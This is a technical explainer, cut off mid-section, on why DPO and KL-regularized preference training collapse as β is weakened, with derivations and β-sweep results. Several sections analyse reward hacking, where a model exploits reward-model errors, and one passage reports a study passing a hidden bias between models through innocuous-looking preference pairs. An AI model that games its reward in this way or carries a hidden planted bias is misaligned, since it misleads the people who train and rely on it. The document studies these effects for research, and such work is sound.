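# Predicting when preference-trained language models collapse as regularization is weakened

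## What does it mean to weaken regularization in preference training?

Preference training is one of the last stages in turning a language model into a useful assistant. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favour answers like the better ones. Nearly every method also includes regularization, which here means anything that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. The most common form is a penalty on that movement, and a number, β, sets the penalty's strength.

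Weakening the penalty often helps, because keeping the new model close to the starting model limits how much it can improve. Past some point, though, lowering β further makes the answers much worse, and sometimes the model stops producing readable text. "Collapse" refers to both outcomes.

### From text prediction to a reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

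$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next, across a very large collection of text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same procedure on a narrower set of examples, each a prompt with an answer worth imitating. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts with the summaries their posters had written, from a set of about 123,000. The paper explains that imitation is not enough because the training loss treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice between synonyms alike, and pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones.

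Comparisons get at quality more directly. A person, or another model acting as judge, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, $y_w$, over the worse, $y_l$. To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r$ and lets the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

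$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95% of the time.

A reward model is a network that supplies the score. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs by taking the SFT model, adding an output layer that returns one number, and minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the human choices. Those choices were noisy, and even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The trained model's output is a proxy reward, an estimate of quality that is most trustworthy for answers similar to the ones people compared.

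### The objective and its solution

The next step trains the language model to score well without straying. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the now standard objective to the language model GPT-2:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of answers that the model in training writes itself. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

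$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To estimate the KL divergence, researchers sample answers from the trained model, compute their log-probabilities under the trained and reference models, and average the difference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of $e$, about 2.72. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats when they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful tone. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so this is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

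β works as a rate of exchange between the two terms. At β = 0.1, an extra nat of divergence is worth paying for only if it brings at least 0.1 of extra reward.

Why charge for divergence at all? Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons. The penalty keeps the model's answers within the range where the reward model is reliable, and it deters the model from settling on one kind of answer. The second effect works through entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

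$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

A model that gives four possible next tokens 25% each has an entropy of 1.39 nats; a model certain of its next token has an entropy of zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out the link as an identity:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

The penalty therefore favours variety and, separately, text that is probable under the reference model. But it does not protect variety very strongly. If the reference model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, training the model to give that answer every time results in a penalty of only $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

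The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm. What remains is the KL divergence between the trained model and a new distribution, plus a constant. KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is that new distribution:

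$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

To get the new probabilities, we multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{\,r/\beta}$ and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. To see what β does, suppose the reference model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10%, and the helpful answer scores 1 point higher.

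| β | Factor in favour of the helpful answer | Its share under the optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

As β goes to infinity, the solution becomes the reference model, and training changes nothing. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the next best or the reference model assigned it a very low probability. A small error in the reward model can therefore determine which answer the trained model gives.

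Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that even a perfect reward would not fix this. At β = 0, any probability placed on a second-best answer lowers the objective, so the optimal model gives only one answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, and says that the KL term only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

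*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that for any β above zero, the optimal model gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers. This conclusion holds only if collapse means that the other answers have a probability of exactly zero. In the table's last row, the vague answer has a probability of 0.04%, so a user would almost never see it.

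### The DPO loss

Training against a reward model takes two networks and a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both, and their method, DPO, is the one in most of the experiments on collapse at small β. The derivation starts from the solution above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

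Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained model in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that needs nothing beyond the preference pairs and the two models' log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l),\qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

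Here $\ell(y)$ is how far training has raised an answer's log-probability above its value under the reference model. The preference margin Δ is how much more it has risen for the better answer than for the worse one. It is zero at the start of training. Each update raises the better answer's log-probability and lowers the worse one's, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

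This loss has no KL term. β only multiplies the margin Δ, so its regularizing effect is indirect. The implied probability that the chosen response is preferred reaches 90% when βΔ is about 2.2, which takes a margin of 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore requires a far larger change in probabilities before the loss levels off. Training may not reach that point, because β also scales the size of each update and, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows, may fail to control how far the model moves.

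### Other restraints on the model

β is only one of the things that hold a model back. A low learning rate makes each update small, and a short run makes few of them. Developers can also stop early, once the KL divergence hits a limit or the loss on held-out pairs stops falling. Reviewing earlier experiments with reward models, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a KL threshold: the penalty bought more proxy reward for the same divergence, but no more true reward. So a statement such as "this model collapses at β = 0.01" means little without the learning rate and the length of the run.

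Another restraint is to add a likelihood term to the loss. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the worse one drops faster. Some developers therefore add $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, divided by the answer's length, which is the SFT loss on the better answer with weight α. Lambert says this keeps the better answer likely in absolute terms, not just relative to the worse one.

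SimPO goes further and drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define an answer's reward as its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and ask the better answer to win by at least a target margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

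The β in this formula scales the reward and is not the coefficient of a KL penalty, so the values of 2.0 to 2.5 that worked well for Meng and colleagues are not comparable to a DPO setting of 0.1. They found that their models stayed fairly close to the starting point even without a penalty, and they attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models.

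Dividing by length was essential. When they trained a model with 7 billion parameters without it, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and it produced long, repetitive text. (AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers; these scores correct for length.) Setting γ too high also led to degeneration. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but concede that without a reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

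Some recent models were trained with no KL penalty, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, according to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. For TMax, a recipe for training computer-terminal agents, Lambert's group found that a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. These cases do not carry over easily to preference training because they rely largely on rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model. Their models also learn from their own samples, which tends to keep them near the starting point even without a penalty. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has neither advantage.

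### What collapse looks like, and how a β sweep finds it

Mode collapse is a loss of variety. Suppose a user asks a model ten times for a name for a new bakery, and each time it suggests "The Golden Crust" with the same sentence about warm bread. A judge who saw only one of these replies would find nothing wrong with it. Degeneration is broken text. Asked how to store a loaf, a degenerate model might reply, "Keep the bread in the bread in the bread bread bread", and continue until it reaches the length limit. Degenerate replies can also be nearly empty or consist of unrelated words, and Lambert adds sudden switches of language and large numbers of special characters.

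Writers do not always separate loss of fluency from loss of diversity. Korbak and colleagues use "distribution collapse" for a loss of both, and mention perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model), entropy and the frequency of repetitions as ways to measure it.

To find where collapse begins, an experimenter runs a β sweep, which means training several copies of one starting model on the same data with the same settings apart from β. In a typical case, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), two 7-billion-parameter models were trained with DPO on about 64,000 preference pairs, at β values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained for up to three passes through the data and kept the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. They then scored every model on AlpacaEval 2 and listed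 the starting model, before DPO, as β = ∞.

A sweep over β can locate the collapse threshold only to within the gap between neighbouring values, and each extra value requires another training run. Wide gaps are risky because quality can drop suddenly rather than fade gradually. In both of the models that Liu and colleagues trained, the score peaked and then dropped within a single halving of β. A developer who keeps lowering β because each run beats the last may therefore get the best model of the series and then, one step later, a model worse than the one training started from. Developers can't predict that step from the scores alone, so researchers look for another measurement that changes first.

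## How close is the best setting to collapse?

In β sweeps that go low enough to find the collapse threshold, quality often drops at the first value tested below the best β, usually 2 or 2.5 times smaller. Complete failure appears at a β between 4 and 20 times smaller than the best one. These figures are for DPO with the starting model as the reference model. A different loss or reference model can change the threshold substantially.

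### The AlpacaEval 2 sweep

Liu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with four answers each, written by various language models and scored by GPT-4. Each training pair used the highest-scoring answer as the better one and a random pick from the other three as the worse one. The two main starting models were fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B (Tulu-2-7B) and Mistral 7B. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, the same way. The results are percentages on AlpacaEval 2.

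| β | Tulu-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (before DPO) | 8.50 | 7.57 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 9.38 | 14.03 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 9.96 | 13.29 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | **10.46** | 16.06 | **5.89** |
| 0.01 | 7.86 | **16.25** | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | degenerate | 12.36 | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | not tried | not tried | degenerate |

For the two larger models, scores rose gradually as β was lowered to its best setting, then dropped sharply below it. Earlier projects had trained both models with DPO at β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.02 raised Tulu-2's score by 1.1 points. Halving β to 0.01 then lowered the score by 2.6 points, to below its starting level, and halving it again made the model degenerate. For Mistral, lowering β to 0.01 raised the score by 2.2 points, and halving it to 0.005 lowered the score by 3.9. Mistral at β = 0.005 was still far better than before DPO, so it had passed its best setting without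 collapsing.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since Liu and colleagues report only one score for each setting. If each of the roughly 800 prompts counted as a win or loss, a score near 10% would have a standard error of about 1 point. By that rough estimate, chance could explain Qwen2's apparent dip and recovery at β = 0.01 and 0.005, as well as the 0.6-point difference between Tulu-2 at β = 0.01 and its starting model. The drops of 2.6 and 3.9 points are harder to explain by chance, and chance in the scoring can't account for degenerate text.

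Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by held-out loss, which is also a form of early stopping. Without it, the same models might have failed at a larger β.

### Seven values of β on eleven benchmarks

A sweep from October 2026 covers a wider range and doesn't depend on a judge model. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the SFT version of OLMo-3-7B, whose weights and training data are public, for one pass through about 209,000 preference pairs at each of seven values of β (0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002). They tested the models on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds.

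Standard DPO did best near β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below it. At β = 0.002 it lost almost all of its performance. The starting model had averaged 39.9% on these benchmarks, so training at this setting destroyed abilities the model already had. Scores collapsed in all four categories, most severely in coding, reasoning and question answering, where they came close to the bottom of their ranges.

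Three of the four models in the two sweeps did best at or near 0.02, despite different data and tests. But both teams tried 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 and nothing in between, so models with somewhat different optima could all have done best at 0.02. This makes the agreement weaker evidence that the models share an optimum.

### The width of the band

Dividing the best β by a failing β gives the width of the band between them as a ratio, which lets us compare models with different optima.

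| Starting model | Best β | First clear drop | Ratio | Complete failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | not reached | above 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.02 | unclear | – | 0.001 | 20 |
| OLMo-3-7B | about 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.002 | 10 |

These ratios are only as precise as the grids. For the first drop in Tulu-2, for example, if the score has a single peak, that peak could be anywhere between β = 0.05 and β = 0.01, and the score falls below its starting level between 0.02 and 0.01. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from barely above 1 to 5.

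Qwen2's ratio of 20 is mostly due to a gap in the tested values. The model was still fine at 0.005, and the next value tested was 0.001, so complete failure begins between 4 and 20 times below the best setting. Mistral's ratio of 2 is also uncertain, since its scores at 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.2 points. If 0.02 is the real optimum, the drop at 0.005 gives a ratio of 4.

Even with these uncertainties, the band is narrow compared with the reduction needed to reach it. The best setting is 5 to 10 times lower than the common default of 0.1, and halving that setting can lose more than the whole search gained.

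### The threshold moves with the method

Dutulescu and colleagues ran their sweep to test GAW-PO, a variant of DPO that changes how the loss treats the worse answer. Standard DPO pushes down every token in that answer, including correct facts and sound steps that a good answer would share. GAW-PO softens the penalty on such tokens. Before training, it computes a gradient for each token of the worse answer: the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that token more likely. It takes the dot product of this gradient with the matching gradient for the better answer, and with the average of the better answers' gradients over the whole dataset, and keeps the larger result, $s_t$. If $s_t$ is large and positive, pushing the token down would also push down good answers. The token's weight is $w_t=\sigma(-s_t/\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|)$, where the maximum runs over the tokens of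 the same answer, and the preference margin becomes

$$\Delta_w=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\sum_t w_t\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})}$$

Under this loss, the average score kept improving as β fell, from 42.0% at β = 0.1 to its highest value, 47.8%, at β = 0.002. That was above every standard DPO run in the sweep. Standard DPO collapsed at β = 0.002, even though it used the same starting model, data and learning rate. The β at which a model collapses therefore depends on the whole training method.

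GAW-PO may protect the model because of which tokens it penalizes most, or just because its penalty is smaller overall. Its formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, which roughly halves the push against the worse answer. To separate the two effects, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two control versions at β = 0.002. One gave every token in the worse answer a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table shows their benchmark results averaged by category.

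| Average score (%) | Before DPO | GAW-PO, β = 0.1 | GAW-PO, β = 0.002 | Uniform weights, β = 0.002 | Random weights, β = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.0 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 55.5 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Coding | 48.5 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 44.7 |
| Question answering | 49.1 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| All 11 benchmarks | 39.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

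Most of the protection against collapse comes from the smaller penalty. Uniform weights alone brought the average to 45.7%, at a setting where standard DPO lost nearly all its ability, and choosing the tokens by their gradients added 2.1 points. Token choice mattered most in coding. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, GAW-PO scored 75.4%, uniform weights 62.4% and random weights 53.9%, compared with 68.8% before DPO. The uniform and random controls had begun to lose coding ability while still improving at mathematics.

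Halving the penalty on the worse answer may help so much because the loss then rises when both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of both answers by 10 nats. Under standard DPO the two changes cancel, so the margin and the loss stay the same. With a weight of 0.489 on the worse answer, the margin falls by 5.1 nats and the loss rises.

GAW-PO may still have a collapse threshold of its own. The sweep stopped at 0.002 while the scores were still rising, and it covered one model family and one dataset.

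The reference model matters as much as the loss. Liu and colleagues repeated their sweep with reference models other than the starting model, so the preference margin no longer started at zero. The table compares the resulting AlpacaEval 2 scores at five values of β.

| Model in training | Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B | its starting point | – | – | 9.38 | 7.86 | degenerate |
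| Tulu-2-7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| Mistral-7B | its starting point | – | – | 14.03 | 16.25 | 12.36 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B after DPO at β = 0.01 | 15.20 | 16.75 | 14.99 | 15.07 | 14.80 |

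With a poorly matched reference, Tulu-2 was already degenerate at β = 0.1, the default that worked well when its own starting point was the reference. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference, Tulu-2 still beat its starting score at 0.01 and broke down only at 0.005. In the last row, the scores stay within 2 points of each other while β changes by a factor of 2,000, so there is hardly any threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model helps when it is similar to the model in training, for example because both come from the same base model. When they used a loss with no reference model, the best β was 100.

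The preference pairs can also shift the threshold. *Antislop* (2025) describes DPO runs on Gemma-3-12B with pairs that teach the model to avoid 1,000 overused expressions. Writing quality fell by less than 1% at β = 1.0 but was markedly lower at 0.3, 0.1 (the usual default) and 0.01.

### Sweeps that find no collapse

Several recent sweeps end before any sign of collapse. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 scores for standard DPO that rise from 6.6% at β = 0.8 to 8.7% at 0.1, 10.4% at 0.05 and 19.2% at 0.01. The smallest β tested gave the best score, so the best setting may be lower still, and the sweep can't show how close that setting is to collapse.

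Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, lowered the regularization strength to 0.002, the value at which OLMo-3 collapsed, and got their best result there. Their Qwen3 models wrote stories, and a judge model compared the stories. A lower learning rate and online training may explain why these models did not collapse. The learning rate was a tenth of the one in the OLMo sweep, and in online training the model keeps producing new pairs of answers for the judge instead of learning from a fixed set.

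In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues found only gradual harm as they lowered β, which seems at first to contradict the idea of a narrow band. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO at three values of β and asked each model 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The starting model made 1,615 of these. After DPO, the number was 1,595 at β = 0.2, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,701 at 0.05, while accuracy fell from 47.4% to 47.2% and then 46.8%.

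The first halving of β added 35 confident errors and the second added 71. The increase seems to accelerate, but three points are too few to establish that. Huang and colleagues report two results for β = 0.1 under the same stated conditions, one with 1,630 errors and one with 1,641, so a difference of about ten errors between settings is weak evidence that β caused it.

This sweep almost certainly did not come near the threshold. Its smallest β, 0.05, is 2.5 times the best setting for Tulu-2, Qwen2 and OLMo-3, and five times Mistral's in the AlpacaEval 2 sweep. Training was also very light, with one pass through 3,000 pairs, while Liu and colleagues trained on up to 64 times as many examples.

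In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained for longer, making ten passes at β = 0.1. Confident errors rose to 2,409 after eight passes, then fell to 2,137 after ten, and accuracy ended at 42.9%. The damage was serious, but it built up over many passes and the model could still answer questions. Longer training at a moderate β therefore doesn't have to end in a sudden collapse.

The gradual and sudden results are compatible because they come from different parts of the β range. Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score mostly rose as β fell from 0.1 to 0.01. So factual reliability can get slightly worse while a judge model's scores improve, and the best β depends on what the developer measures. Of the three settings, β = 0.2 produced the fewest confident errors, but the model was most factually accurate before preference training.

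### Is the drop really abrupt?

The grids are too coarse to distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop, because neighbouring values differ by a factor of 2 or more. Tulu-2 falls from 10.46 to 7.86 between β = 0.02 and β = 0.01, but with no runs between those values, the fall could be sudden or spread evenly across the interval.

The scores can also exaggerate how suddenly a model collapses. Suppose a correct solution takes 500 tokens, and the model has a small chance of making a fatal mistake at each one. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 1% cuts the share of solutions without a fatal mistake from 61% to less than 1%. The error rate may have grown smoothly as β fell, but a benchmark scored only on final answers would show a sudden collapse. The label "degenerate" has the same problem because it doesn't distinguish a model that sometimes repeats itself from one that writes nothing readable.

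Some evidence suggests that the narrow band isn't just an artefact of one benchmark or evaluation method. Sharp deterioration appears both when a judge model scores the outputs and when the answers can be checked directly, and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a similarly narrow region near β = 0.01 in tests of Mistral's logic.

Kruzhilov shows that β also scales the size of each update, so a sweep over β at a fixed learning rate changes both the regularization strength and the update size. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for each β. They used DPO to pass a hidden bias from one model to another through ordinary-looking preference pairs. At least on this task, models trained at β = 0.02 and below either lost coherence or barely learned the bias, even with a tuned learning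 rate.

A finer sweep of β would answer the question. Starting from 0.02 and dividing β by 1.2 each time, an experimenter would need eight more values to get below 0.005. Using three seeds for each value would require 24 training runs. Dutulescu and colleagues put one run of their 7-billion-parameter model at about 40 GPU-hours, so the whole sweep would take about 960 GPU-hours.

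## Why can a small change in β have a large effect?

β enters the optimal model through the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so a small reduction in β can multiply an answer's probability many thousands of times. If the reward model overrates a rare, flawed answer, that answer stays almost invisible while β is large and then takes over within a narrow range of β.

### The two-answer threshold

Take one prompt with a good answer $g$ and a flawed answer $f$. The reward wrongly scores the flawed answer higher, by a reward gap $G=r(f)-r(g)$. Under the reference model, the flawed answer is $N$ times rarer than the good one. Dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels the total $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

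$$\log\frac{\pi^*(f\mid x)}{\pi^*(g\mid x)}=\frac{G}{\beta}-\log N$$

The left side is the log-odds of the flawed answer over the good one. It starts at $-\log N$ in the reference model, and training adds $G/\beta$. The two answers are equally likely when

$$\beta=\frac{G}{\log N}$$

Below this value, the flawed answer dominates. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives the same probability ratio and uses it to explain reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward.

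For an example reward gap of 1, the table shows the β at which the flawed answer reaches a given share of the two answers' combined probability.

| Flawed answer is rarer by a factor of | 10% share | 50% share | 90% share | Ratio of first β to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.088 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 1.4 |
| 1 trillion | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 1.2 |

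As β falls, rarer flaws take over later and more sharply. The ratio in the last column equals $(\log N+\log 9)/(\log N-\log 9)$, so it depends only on rarity. A larger reward gap raises the threshold β but doesn't make the change more gradual.

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so whole answers can be far rarer than one in a trillion. A 200-token text that is half as probable per token as a good answer is $2^{200}$ times rarer. If its reward is higher by 1, it becomes more probable than the good answer once β falls below 0.0072, and its share of their combined probability rises from 10% to 90% while β falls by 3%. A flaw that can be worded in many ways is less rare than this, because the probabilities of all the wordings add up.

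Each halving of β also has a larger effect than the one before. With a gap of 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies them by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

### Why quality improves first

With only these two answers, lowering β can only do harm. Adding a third shows why quality rises before it falls. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 99% of the time, a better answer 1% of the time and a flawed answer once in a million. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.5, so it is right about the better answer and wrong about the flawed one. The optimal model then gives each answer this often:

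| β | Plain | Better | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 11% | 0.004% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.025 | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 99.998% |

Quality improves as β falls to 0.1, then collapses when β is halved again to 0.05. The answers at β = 0.1 show little sign of this, since a sample of 50 would contain, on average, fewer than one flawed answer.

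In the example, the better answer overtakes the plain one at β = 0.22, and the flawed answer overtakes the better one at β = 0.054, about a quarter of that value. A more accurate reward model would widen the band between improvement and collapse by shrinking the flawed answer's lead in reward, so that it overtakes the better answer only at a lower β.

The KL penalty can't distinguish useful rare answers from flawed ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that staying close to the reference model limits how much the probability of reward hacking can change, so hacking stays rare if it was rare to begin with. But the penalty depends only on the trained model and the reference, and would be the same if different answers were correct. Lowering β to make useful rare answers more likely therefore also makes any flawed answer that scores well more likely.

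### How large does the reward error have to be?

The two-answer threshold exists only if the reward ranks the flawed answer above the good one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) covers ties, which arise when a program marks answers right or wrong and a flawed answer passes. The rewards are then equal, so $G/\beta$ is zero and each prompt's ratio of flawed to correct answers stays at its reference value for every β. The average over many prompts can still shift, because a small β gives more weight to prompts where correct answers used to be rare.

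*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured a large reward error in a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The researchers searched for token sequences that the model would overrate, swapping tokens to raise the score. The best 133-token sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the usual output of the chat model Llama 2. Its log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340 nats, or −10 nats per token. With these numbers, the threshold formula gives β = 1.90/1,340, or about 0.0014. Even this threshold is probably too high, because Llama 2's ordinary answers would also score better as β fell.

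Gibberish this improbable is therefore an unlikely cause of collapse at β = 0.01, although reward scales differ between methods. A moderately improbable flaw could take over at that β. Tulu-2's score dropped between β = 0.02 and 0.01. With a reward gap of 1, that drop would fit a flaw $e^{50}$ to $e^{100}$ times less probable than a good answer. Over 200 tokens, that is only 1.3 to 1.6 times less probable per token.

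Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty of any strength can fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under any exponential distribution. The reward gap $G$ then grows faster than $\log N$ as errors become more extreme, so $G/\log N$ has no upper limit. A model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while its answers are no better.

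The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality keeps rising as β approaches zero instead of collapsing. The two reward models it tested looked light-tailed. But according to the paper, errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice, so this result may not apply.

### Why a KL penalty is weak against rare answers

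So far, the reward gap has been a given. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show how DPO can acquire one from preference data that contain no flawed answer at all. In their construction, a learner has $n$ preference pairs for a single prompt with four possible answers:

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
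| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 |
| Worthless | the rest | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two rare answers is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. For large $n$, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrong. If it does, the bad answer seems to lead the safe one by 1/2 and is $n$ times rarer, so it takes over at

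$$\beta=\frac{1}{2\log n}$$

The β needed to keep DPO safe is 0.072 for a thousand pairs and 0.036 for a million. A thousand times as much data only halves it, partly because the construction makes the rare answers rarer as $n$ grows.

A high β also causes a problem, because the model then learns too little from rewards that are correct. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a second prompt to show that no β avoids both problems. For any β, DPO can lose an amount of reward that shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$. Adding an SFT loss on the better answers doesn't help, because the rare answers are absent from the data and the added loss is the same for the right guess and the wrong one.

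Their remedy is to add a second penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

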